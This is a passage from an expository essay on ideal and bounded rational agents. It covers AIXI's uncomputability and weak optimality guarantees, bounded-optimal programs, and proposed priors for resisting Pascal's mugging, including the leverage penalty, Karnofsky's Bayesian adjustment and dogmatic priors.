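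The margin has to be small compared with what is at stake. If an agent's utility is at most 1 and its wallet is worth 10⁻⁹, a margin of 10⁻⁶ would permit handing the wallet to anyone who asked. A margin of 10⁻¹² would prevent this but take longer to compute. No positive margin guarantees the best choice in every case.

### What AIXI would have to compute

AIXI is a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as an ideal for artificial intelligence with unlimited computing power. In each cycle it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later ones count for less, so their total is bounded and de Blanc's theorem does not apply. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is guaranteed to maximise expected cumulative reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily.

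Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can carry out AIXI's policy, using another environment that contradicts its predictor. If the policy were computable, some computable environment could simulate it and give a reward of 0 until the agent first deviates from the simulation, and a reward of 1 forever after. AIXI learns to predict the rewards that follow from its own behaviour, so its expected reward shrinks towards 0 and eventually falls below the weight that AIXI gave the environment at the start. Deviating would be worth at least that weight, so the policy would not be optimal, which contradicts the definition of AIXI.

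Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right answer, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Above this level, an agent would need an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as whether a program halts. Their results include these:

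| | Exactly optimal | Within a fixed margin |
|---|---|---|
| Known, computable environment | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, revised definition | At most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |
| AIXI, original definition with no end date | At most two levels above | At most one level above, and for some versions not limit computable |

Part of the difficulty comes from ties, as with options A and B. Finding out which of two unequal values is larger is easier than finding out whether two values are equal, and a margin removes the need to check for equality. The original definition also counts only rewards in histories that continue forever, which is a problem because some hypotheses stop producing predictions. The revised definition counts every reward the agent receives.

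Even with the revised definition, allowing a margin of error doesn't always make AIXI computable. Leike and Hutter construct a version for which any policy within 1/9 of optimal would solve the halting problem. The chooser in the example with A and B could bound its error after any number of steps. AIXI can't do this with its prior, because programs that have not yet produced output may still do so and add to the probability of some hypothesis.

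### How little AIXI's optimality guarantees

A computable approximation of AIXI would not settle how good AIXI's choices are. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that, whatever the prior, no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class of environments includes all computable ones, so Pareto optimality gives no reason to prefer AIXI to any other policy in that class.

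Suppose policy B does better than policy A in one environment. The two must at some point take different actions after the same history. Another environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is A's and 0 forever otherwise. B does worse than A there, so B isn't at least as good as A in every environment. This argument works even if A never does anything. It resembles the rival-gods objection to Pascal's wager.

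Jan Leike notes in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that the rewarding and punishing environment needs only finitely many states. The guarantee therefore still fails when the class is restricted to environments with finitely many states.

Another proposal is to rank policies by their average reward under the universal prior. AIXI comes first by definition, but only if the ranking uses AIXI's own prior. "Universal" means only that every computable environment has positive weight, and the weights depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Leike and Hutter use this freedom to construct a prior they call dogmatic.

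For any computable policy, a prior can put nearly all its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives a reward of 0 forever after any deviation. While the agent follows the policy, it sees exactly what it would see if deviations went unpunished, so its experience never counts as evidence against the punishment. In one case, the agent gives this environment a probability of about 0.99. Deviating is then worth at most 0.0099, so the agent follows the policy as long as doing so is worth more than 0.01.

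The policy can be poor. If it predicts every third digit of a binary sequence correctly and the others incorrectly, AIXI gets a third of the digits right, while random guessing would get half. Unlike Bostrom's Pascal, this agent assigns a very high probability to the threat being genuine. But it correctly maximises expected utility given its prior, and its utilities are bounded.

Other notions of optimality fare little better:

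| Notion | Requirement | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality in the true environment | The highest expected reward there | The agent must know the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | No policy is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy qualifies |
| Highest average under a universal prior | The best weighted score | Depends on the choice of prior |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero | No policy achieves it in every computable environment |
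| Weak asymptotic optimality | The average shortfall shrinks to zero | AIXI fails, though an agent called BayesExp succeeds |

BayesExp succeeds by exploring more than AIXI does, which requires taking actions that it expects to bring large losses or serious danger. An agent can also meet the last standard by falling into a trap from which nothing good is possible, because its shortfall is then zero. Leike and Hutter conclude that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or subjective.

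Some narrower guarantees still hold. AIXI learns to predict the value of the policy it follows, though not of policies it never tries. It also predicts sequences successfully if it maximises only the next reward, because a threat about the distant future then has no effect.

### Replacing rewards with other goals

AIXI pursues rewards, whereas agents in decision theory may care about anything. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, generalise AIXI to any continuous utility function on histories and prove that an optimal policy exists for every such function. Continuity means roughly that events far enough in the future can make only a small difference to utility.

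Bounded utility alone does not ensure that a best policy exists. In one of their examples, an agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at time t, and nothing if it never presses it. Utility never exceeds 1, but waiting one more step before pressing is always better, so no policy is best. The utility function is not continuous, because the reward approaches 1 as the wait grows but waiting forever is worth 0.

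A continuous utility function must be bounded here, because the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step. Suppose an agent values a life by the number of days before the first bad one. As that number grows, utility rises without limit, so it cannot approach any finite value assigned to a life with no bad days. The utility function is therefore discontinuous at that life, and Wyeth and Hutter's proof does not apply. Their agents can have many different goals, but they cannot value every good day equally with no limit on the total.

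Under the more general goals, it also matters what happens when a hypothesis stops making predictions. One can treat this as the agent's death or as ignorance about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 each time, with no risk of ending the predictions. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the predictions end before the reward arrives. The first reward has a weight of 1/2, and each later reward has half the weight of the one before it.

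| | Always take action 1 | Always take action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions end because the agent dies | 1 | 2/3 |
| Predictions end and the agent assumes the worst possible rewards afterwards | 1 | 4/3 |

Under the ignorance interpretation, action 2 is better because the worst possible reward in this environment is 1. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a lack of predictions tends to coincide with death, but they say that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

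Assuming the worst has a computational advantage. If utility is never negative and a program can approximate it from below, then a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. This can fail when missing predictions are treated as death and some rewards are negative. Even when it works, the approximation doesn't show how far it is below the true value, so it doesn't give a computable way to choose the best action.

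### The best program for a given machine

A less ambitious goal is to find the best program that a particular machine can run. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian call a program bounded optimal if no other program for that machine does better in the same environment. A program that eventually finds the best chess move may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would score badly, while a cruder program that moves in time could be the best available.

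An agent could instead try to calculate how long to deliberate on each decision. But that calculation also takes time, and it may be harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by letting the designer compare whole programs in advance. They assume that each machine can run only finitely many programs, so if every program's score is finite, one of them must be best.

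Finding it may still be difficult, but they show how to construct such programs for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting system as an example. They also define a weaker, asymptotic standard, based on how complexity theory compares algorithms, and construct programs that meet it under any time pressure.

This proof about a decision procedure avoids the impossibility results by limiting its scope. A bounded-optimal program is reliable only on its own machine and in its own environment. The designer also has to supply the utilities used to score programs. If those utilities are unbounded and the environment includes Pascal's muggers, the best program may be one that pays them.

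*Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond 2025) studies agents who use incomplete decision trees. A decision tree maps out the choices and chance events that may follow a decision. A tree for a real problem is usually too large to analyse, so the agent cuts off some branches and replaces each with an estimate of what it would be worth. The agent then works backwards from the ends of the shortened tree as usual.

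Suppose a chess player knows that one move is worth 0.5. A second move is equally likely to lead to a position worth 0.3 or to one that the player has no time to analyse. If the player estimates the latter position at 0.8, the second move is worth 0.55 and is the better choice, but if the estimate is 0.6, it is worth only 0.45 and the first move is better. Chess programs use estimates in much the same way.

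Hammond also allows the tree to grow in ways the agent could not have modelled, as when the sorceress Circe tells Odysseus about the Sirens and how to hear them safely. He argues that an extended form of expected utility theory still applies to finite trees, with the estimates in place of the missing outcomes. Pascal could treat the possibility that the mugger has magical powers as one of these unanalysed branches. He would then multiply his estimate for the branch by its probability, but Hammond's theory does not determine either number.

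## Making larger stakes less probable in advance

An agent could keep its utilities unbounded, count every probability, and still refuse the mugger if its prior made large promises improbable enough. Whether this works depends on how fast the probability falls. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a stranger's promise to save one life. The table shows the expected number of lives saved for three ways the probability could fall as the promised number, N, rises.

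| Lives promised (N) | Probability 0.001/√N | Probability 0.001/N | Probability 0.001/N² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 | 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁵ |

If the probability that the mugger keeps a promise of size N falls as 1/N, the expected payoff stays constant, so the mugger gains nothing by promising more. If the probability falls faster, the expected payoff shrinks towards zero. If it falls more slowly, the expected payoff grows without limit, so a large enough promise will always outweigh the value of the wallet. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* proposes a prior of the 1/N kind to limit an agent's losses. The limit may still be too high, because an agent who values the wallet at less than 0.001 lives would hand it over for a promise of any size.

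The agent also needs a reason to let the probability fall this fast. The LessWrong post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that doubting whether the mugger has the money doesn't provide one if he would produce it by magic, because the same magic would produce any amount. A preference for simple hypotheses doesn't provide one either, since a short program can specify an enormous payoff.

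### Few people can affect very many

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for making larger stakes less probable in advance that doesn't depend on muggers. Suppose that, in a world of a million people, each person's fate is controlled by at most one other person. Then at most 1,000 people can each control the fates of 1,000 others, so someone picked at random has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one of them.

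Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) calls a prior based on this argument a leverage penalty. His version assumes that each person's fate is decided on at most ten occasions, with at most ten people responsible each time. In any finite population, the chance of being responsible for the fates of X people is then at most 100/X. The bound also assumes that, before looking at the evidence, an agent should regard itself as a random member of the population.

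Hanson's argument is based on counting people, but the mugger in Bostrom's dialogue offers all the extra days to Pascal himself. A defender could extend the argument by counting days of life instead. If Pascal will live for 10¹⁸ days, he decides whether to hand over his wallet on only one of them, so a randomly chosen day of his life has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of being that day.

People can still believe that they have a great deal of influence under the penalty. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies within reach could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the roughly 10¹¹ humans who have lived so far determine whether this happens. The leverage penalty gives anyone a prior probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸ of being so influential. Overcoming that takes only about 226 bits of evidence. The eyes supply more than that in a second, so looking around the room is enough if only early humans have experiences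 like ours.

### Evidence that can never be sufficient

The difficulty comes with larger numbers. Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who offers to save a googolplex (10^(10^100)) of lives for five dollars. The agent puts the probability at one in a googolplex and refuses. The mugger then tears open the sky in front of a screaming crowd and displays the machine that will save the lives.

By Bayes's rule, the agent should multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the mugger is honest than if he is not. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of sensory experience could not provide a ratio above 10^(10^26), even on absurdly generous assumptions. The best possible result is therefore:

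10^−(10^100) × 10^(10^26) = 10^−(10^100 − 10^26)

Subtracting 10^26 from 10^100 makes almost no difference, so the agent remains certain that the mugger is lying. This is unavoidable, because the chance that all the agent's neurons have rearranged themselves to fake the experience is higher than one in a googolplex. Yudkowsky calls such an agent Pascal's Muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

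The same agent would reason badly about physics. Suppose a colleague finds simple equations that exactly fit all the data on dark energy. If the equations are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, which would give people on Earth enormous influence over how many people ever live. For that reason, the agent must reject the equations, however well they fit the data.

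### Acting on a claim without believing it

The agent might still act sensibly. If the prior probability is 1/N and the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest, the new probability is about 10⁹/N. Multiplying this by N lives gives about a billion expected lives, so the agent should pay. The result is the same for every N this large, so the agent's decision depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the size of the promise.

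With a prior of exactly 1/N, though, the agent should probably pay before seeing any evidence, since five dollars is a low price for one expected life. It could even bargain the price down by offering a penny for 1/500 as many lives. That promise would be 500 times as probable, so the penny would also buy one expected life.

There are also infinitely many promises to consider. If each contributes one expected life, the total is infinite, as in the St Petersburg gamble.

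Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with a complexity penalty. If it takes 100 bits to specify the mugger's story, its prior probability falls to about 10⁻³⁰/N, and his promise is worth 10⁻³⁰ lives instead of one. The complexity weights of all the hypotheses add up to no more than 1, so their total contribution is finite. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply, because this prior lacks the computable lower bound that the theorem requires.

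Yudkowsky remains uneasy about an agent that pays five dollars while almost certain that this achieves nothing. He proposes a further amendment for when strong evidence supports something the agent thought practically impossible. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the agent then finds evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 10¹⁰. Bayes's rule raises the probability only to about 10⁻⁹⁰. Yudkowsky would instead reconsider both the prior and the strength of the evidence, because someone with well-calibrated probabilities should hardly ever be in this situation.

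His imaginary mugger has a good reply. If a hole in the sky would persuade the agent, and its likelihood ratio is at most 10^(10^26), then the agent's present probability for the mugger's claim cannot consistently be much below 10^−(10^26). Multiplying that probability by a googolplex lives still gives an unimaginably large expected number of lives, so the agent should pay now.

Yudkowsky admits the inconsistency but considers it acceptable for a reasoner with limited computing power. Someone who gives a mathematical conjecture a 50% chance of being true may raise this to 90% after seeing a crucial lemma, even though the conjecture followed from the axioms all along. Similarly, an agent could discover a mistake in its prior by seeing a real hole in the sky, but not by imagining one. This is a reasonable account of how people learn, but an agent that revises its prior this way no longer maximises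 expected utility by the prior it started with. Yudkowsky describes the amendment as somewhat underspecified and the general problem as wide open.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell proposed a different way to discount large claims in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He starts by observing that most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars more than one with three reviews averaging 5. The website BeerAdvocate accounts for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

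Karnofsky applies the same idea to the value of actions. Suppose experience suggests that this value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone then estimates that a particular action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X. Bayes's rule gives a weighted average of the prior mean and the estimate, with each weighted by 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

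(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X/(1 + X²)

When X is 1, the adjusted estimate is 0.5. When X is 10, it is about 0.1, and when X is 1,000, it is about 0.001. A more extravagant claim is therefore worth less. Karnofsky contrasts this with assuming a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless, which seems cautious. If X is a million, the action is still worth 100 on that assumption, but only about one millionth under his formula.

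The result depends on the error growing in proportion to the claim. If the error has a standard deviation of 1 however large the claim is, the adjusted estimate for a claim of X is X/2, which grows without limit as X does. Proportional error is plausible for a mugger who offers no evidence, but less so for a careful calculation that yields a large number.

The result depends even more on the normal distribution, whose tails shrink extremely fast. The next table replaces it with a Cauchy distribution of scale 1, centred on zero, and leaves everything else unchanged:

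| Claimed value X | Adjusted estimate, normal prior | Adjusted estimate, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.95 |

Under the Cauchy prior, the chance of a value above X falls roughly as 1/X, and the adjusted estimate levels off instead of shrinking. If that chance fell only as 1/√X, the adjusted estimate would grow roughly as √X, and a large enough promised payoff would again outweigh the alternatives. Karnofsky's adjustment therefore has to meet the same condition as Hanson's penalty.

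Karnofsky agreed that this was the crucial question, according to *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, an essay replying to him. He thought that any prior with a more slowly shrinking tail would have strange and problematic implications. Commenting on Karnofsky's post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust rough estimates towards a prior, but denied that the right prior for the mugger's offer is normal or log-normal (normal on a logarithmic scale). Ord also pointed out that Karnofsky was objecting to raw estimates, not to the rule of maximising expected value.

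### How thin the tail can be

A normal prior is hard to reconcile with what people already know. As *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* notes, a value ten standard deviations from the mean has about 10⁻²² times the probability density of the mean. The essay quotes Carl Shulman's observation that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charitable spending in rich ones. Under a normal prior, fewer than one charity in hundreds of billions should be more than seven standard deviations above the median.

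Shulman also derived an absurd conclusion from such priors. If humanity is likely to survive and flourish for a very long time, then some cheap efforts to prevent extinction, such as tracking asteroids, were immensely valuable. But these priors assign almost no probability to any effort being that valuable, so they imply, without any evidence about the dangers humanity faces, that it has almost no chance of a long and flourishing future.

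A prior can satisfy the 1/N condition without being this extreme. The essay considers a distribution in which every charity saves at least ten lives per million dollars. The chance of saving at least 1,000 is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of saving at least 100,000 is 1 in a million. Multiplying the number of lives by its probability gives 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. For 10¹⁵ lives, the product is one millionth.

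Good evidence can overcome a prior of one in a million. The essay compares this with meeting an acquaintance in a foreign country. The odds against any given person there being that acquaintance may be billions to one, but a short conversation leaves hardly any doubt. An agent with this kind of prior could ignore an unsupported promise and still respond to a well-supported claim about large stakes.

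### Rewards and punishments that cancel

Some people think no special prior is necessary because, as one of Yudkowsky's readers objected, paying might just as easily kill N people as save them. Other beings might also reward people who keep their wallets.

But the two probabilities would have to be almost exactly equal. Suppose N is 10³⁰, and the agent assigns a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ to the mugger saving N people if paid. If the probability that he will instead kill N people is lower by just one part in a trillion, the difference is 10⁻²⁸, and paying saves 100 people in expectation. The two probabilities would have to differ by less than 10⁻³⁰ to bring this below one person, and by less than one in a googolplex if N were a googolplex.

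Having no reason to favour either possibility sometimes justifies treating them as exactly equally probable, as when someone chooses between two identical doors. The agent can't use that argument here, because the mugger has said that he will save people. *Pascal's Muggle* points out that a mugger who intends to save people is not exactly as likely to say so as one who intends to kill them, so his statement would make the probabilities unequal even if they had been equal beforehand. If liars outnumber honest muggers, the two sides still don't cancel, and the calculation favours refusing just as overwhelmingly.

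Cancellation is also unclear when there are infinitely many possibilities. If the possible gains and losses both have infinite totals, as in the Pasadena game, whether they cancel depends on the order of addition. A defender of cancellation has to say why one order is correct. A leverage penalty makes exact cancellation unnecessary because it keeps the remaining difference small.

### When the universe itself is vast

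The AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that a leverage penalty doesn't solve the problem when an agent is evaluating whole universes. The penalty makes it improbable that one person controls the fates of N others, but not that N people exist with ordinary lives and choices. If the laws of physics allow a universe with 3^^^3 people, the expected number of happy people can be enormous or undefined even if nobody has much influence.

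An agent that counts only the direct effects of its own actions may be able to ignore this. But suppose 3^^^3 people reason the same way and each is deciding whether to give five dollars to save one life. If the agent treats its decision as settling what all of them do, 3^^^3 lives depend on it, even though each person can save only one.

Some ordinary questions also require comparing whole futures. A comment on *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, quotes Christiano as saying that he became unhappy with unbounded utilities when he tried to answer questions such as how valuable it is to accelerate technological progress. He could find no workable way to get coherent answers if utility rose in proportion to population.

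Yudkowsky's account of his combined prior suggests a possible reply. He imagines that each possible universe has a fixed amount of reality, which depends on its simplicity and is shared among everything in it. Each person in a universe of N people then has 1/N of the total. If the agent values people's happiness in proportion to their share of reality, a universe of a googolplex happy people contributes no more than an equally simple one with a single happy person. This makes the sums finite, but each person counts for less as the population grows, which is very close to putting a bound on utility. Yudkowsky says he finds this part of the philosophy confusing.

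### Evidence or convenience

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends a prior that lowers the probability of large effects in proportion to their size and gives infinite ones a probability of zero. It acknowledges the charge of motivated reasoning: people should decide what is likely before deciding what to do, but this prior treats some claims as false because of what they would require people to do.

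Karnofsky tried to avoid this charge by basing his prior on life experience, but everyday decisions provide very little evidence about whether someone has magical powers. They are also a biased sample, since people mostly observe small effects that appear within their lifetimes. As *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* puts it, seeing a million white swans in the northern hemisphere doesn't justify odds of a million to one that the first swan in the southern hemisphere will be white.

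The defender of the dogmatic prior compares it with Occam's razor. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If every sequence of 100 tosses was equally likely at the start, the next toss still has an even chance of landing tails. To learn anything from the first 99, we have to assume in advance that simple patterns are more likely, and we cannot justify that assumption by its past success without circular reasoning. If people may adopt Occam's razor because they cannot manage without it, perhaps they may adopt the dogmatic prior for the same reason.

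A commenter replied that usefulness does not single out Occam's razor, because someone could learn equally well with a bias towards simplicity that makes an exception for one favourite complicated hypothesis. Unlike Occam's razor, a penalty on utility also depends on what people want, so two people with the same evidence could disagree about physics because only one of them cares about distant strangers. Hanson's argument is better in this respect, since it relies on how many people can hold positions of influence, but it supports a penalty only on influence, and only if the population is finite.

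Even a fully justified prior would not help when the probabilities are known. The essay's author concedes this in a comment, and describes the prior as a loophole that avoids most reckless choices in practice. The devil's tickets have stated probabilities, so someone who believes them must still choose among timidity, recklessness and non-transitive preferences.
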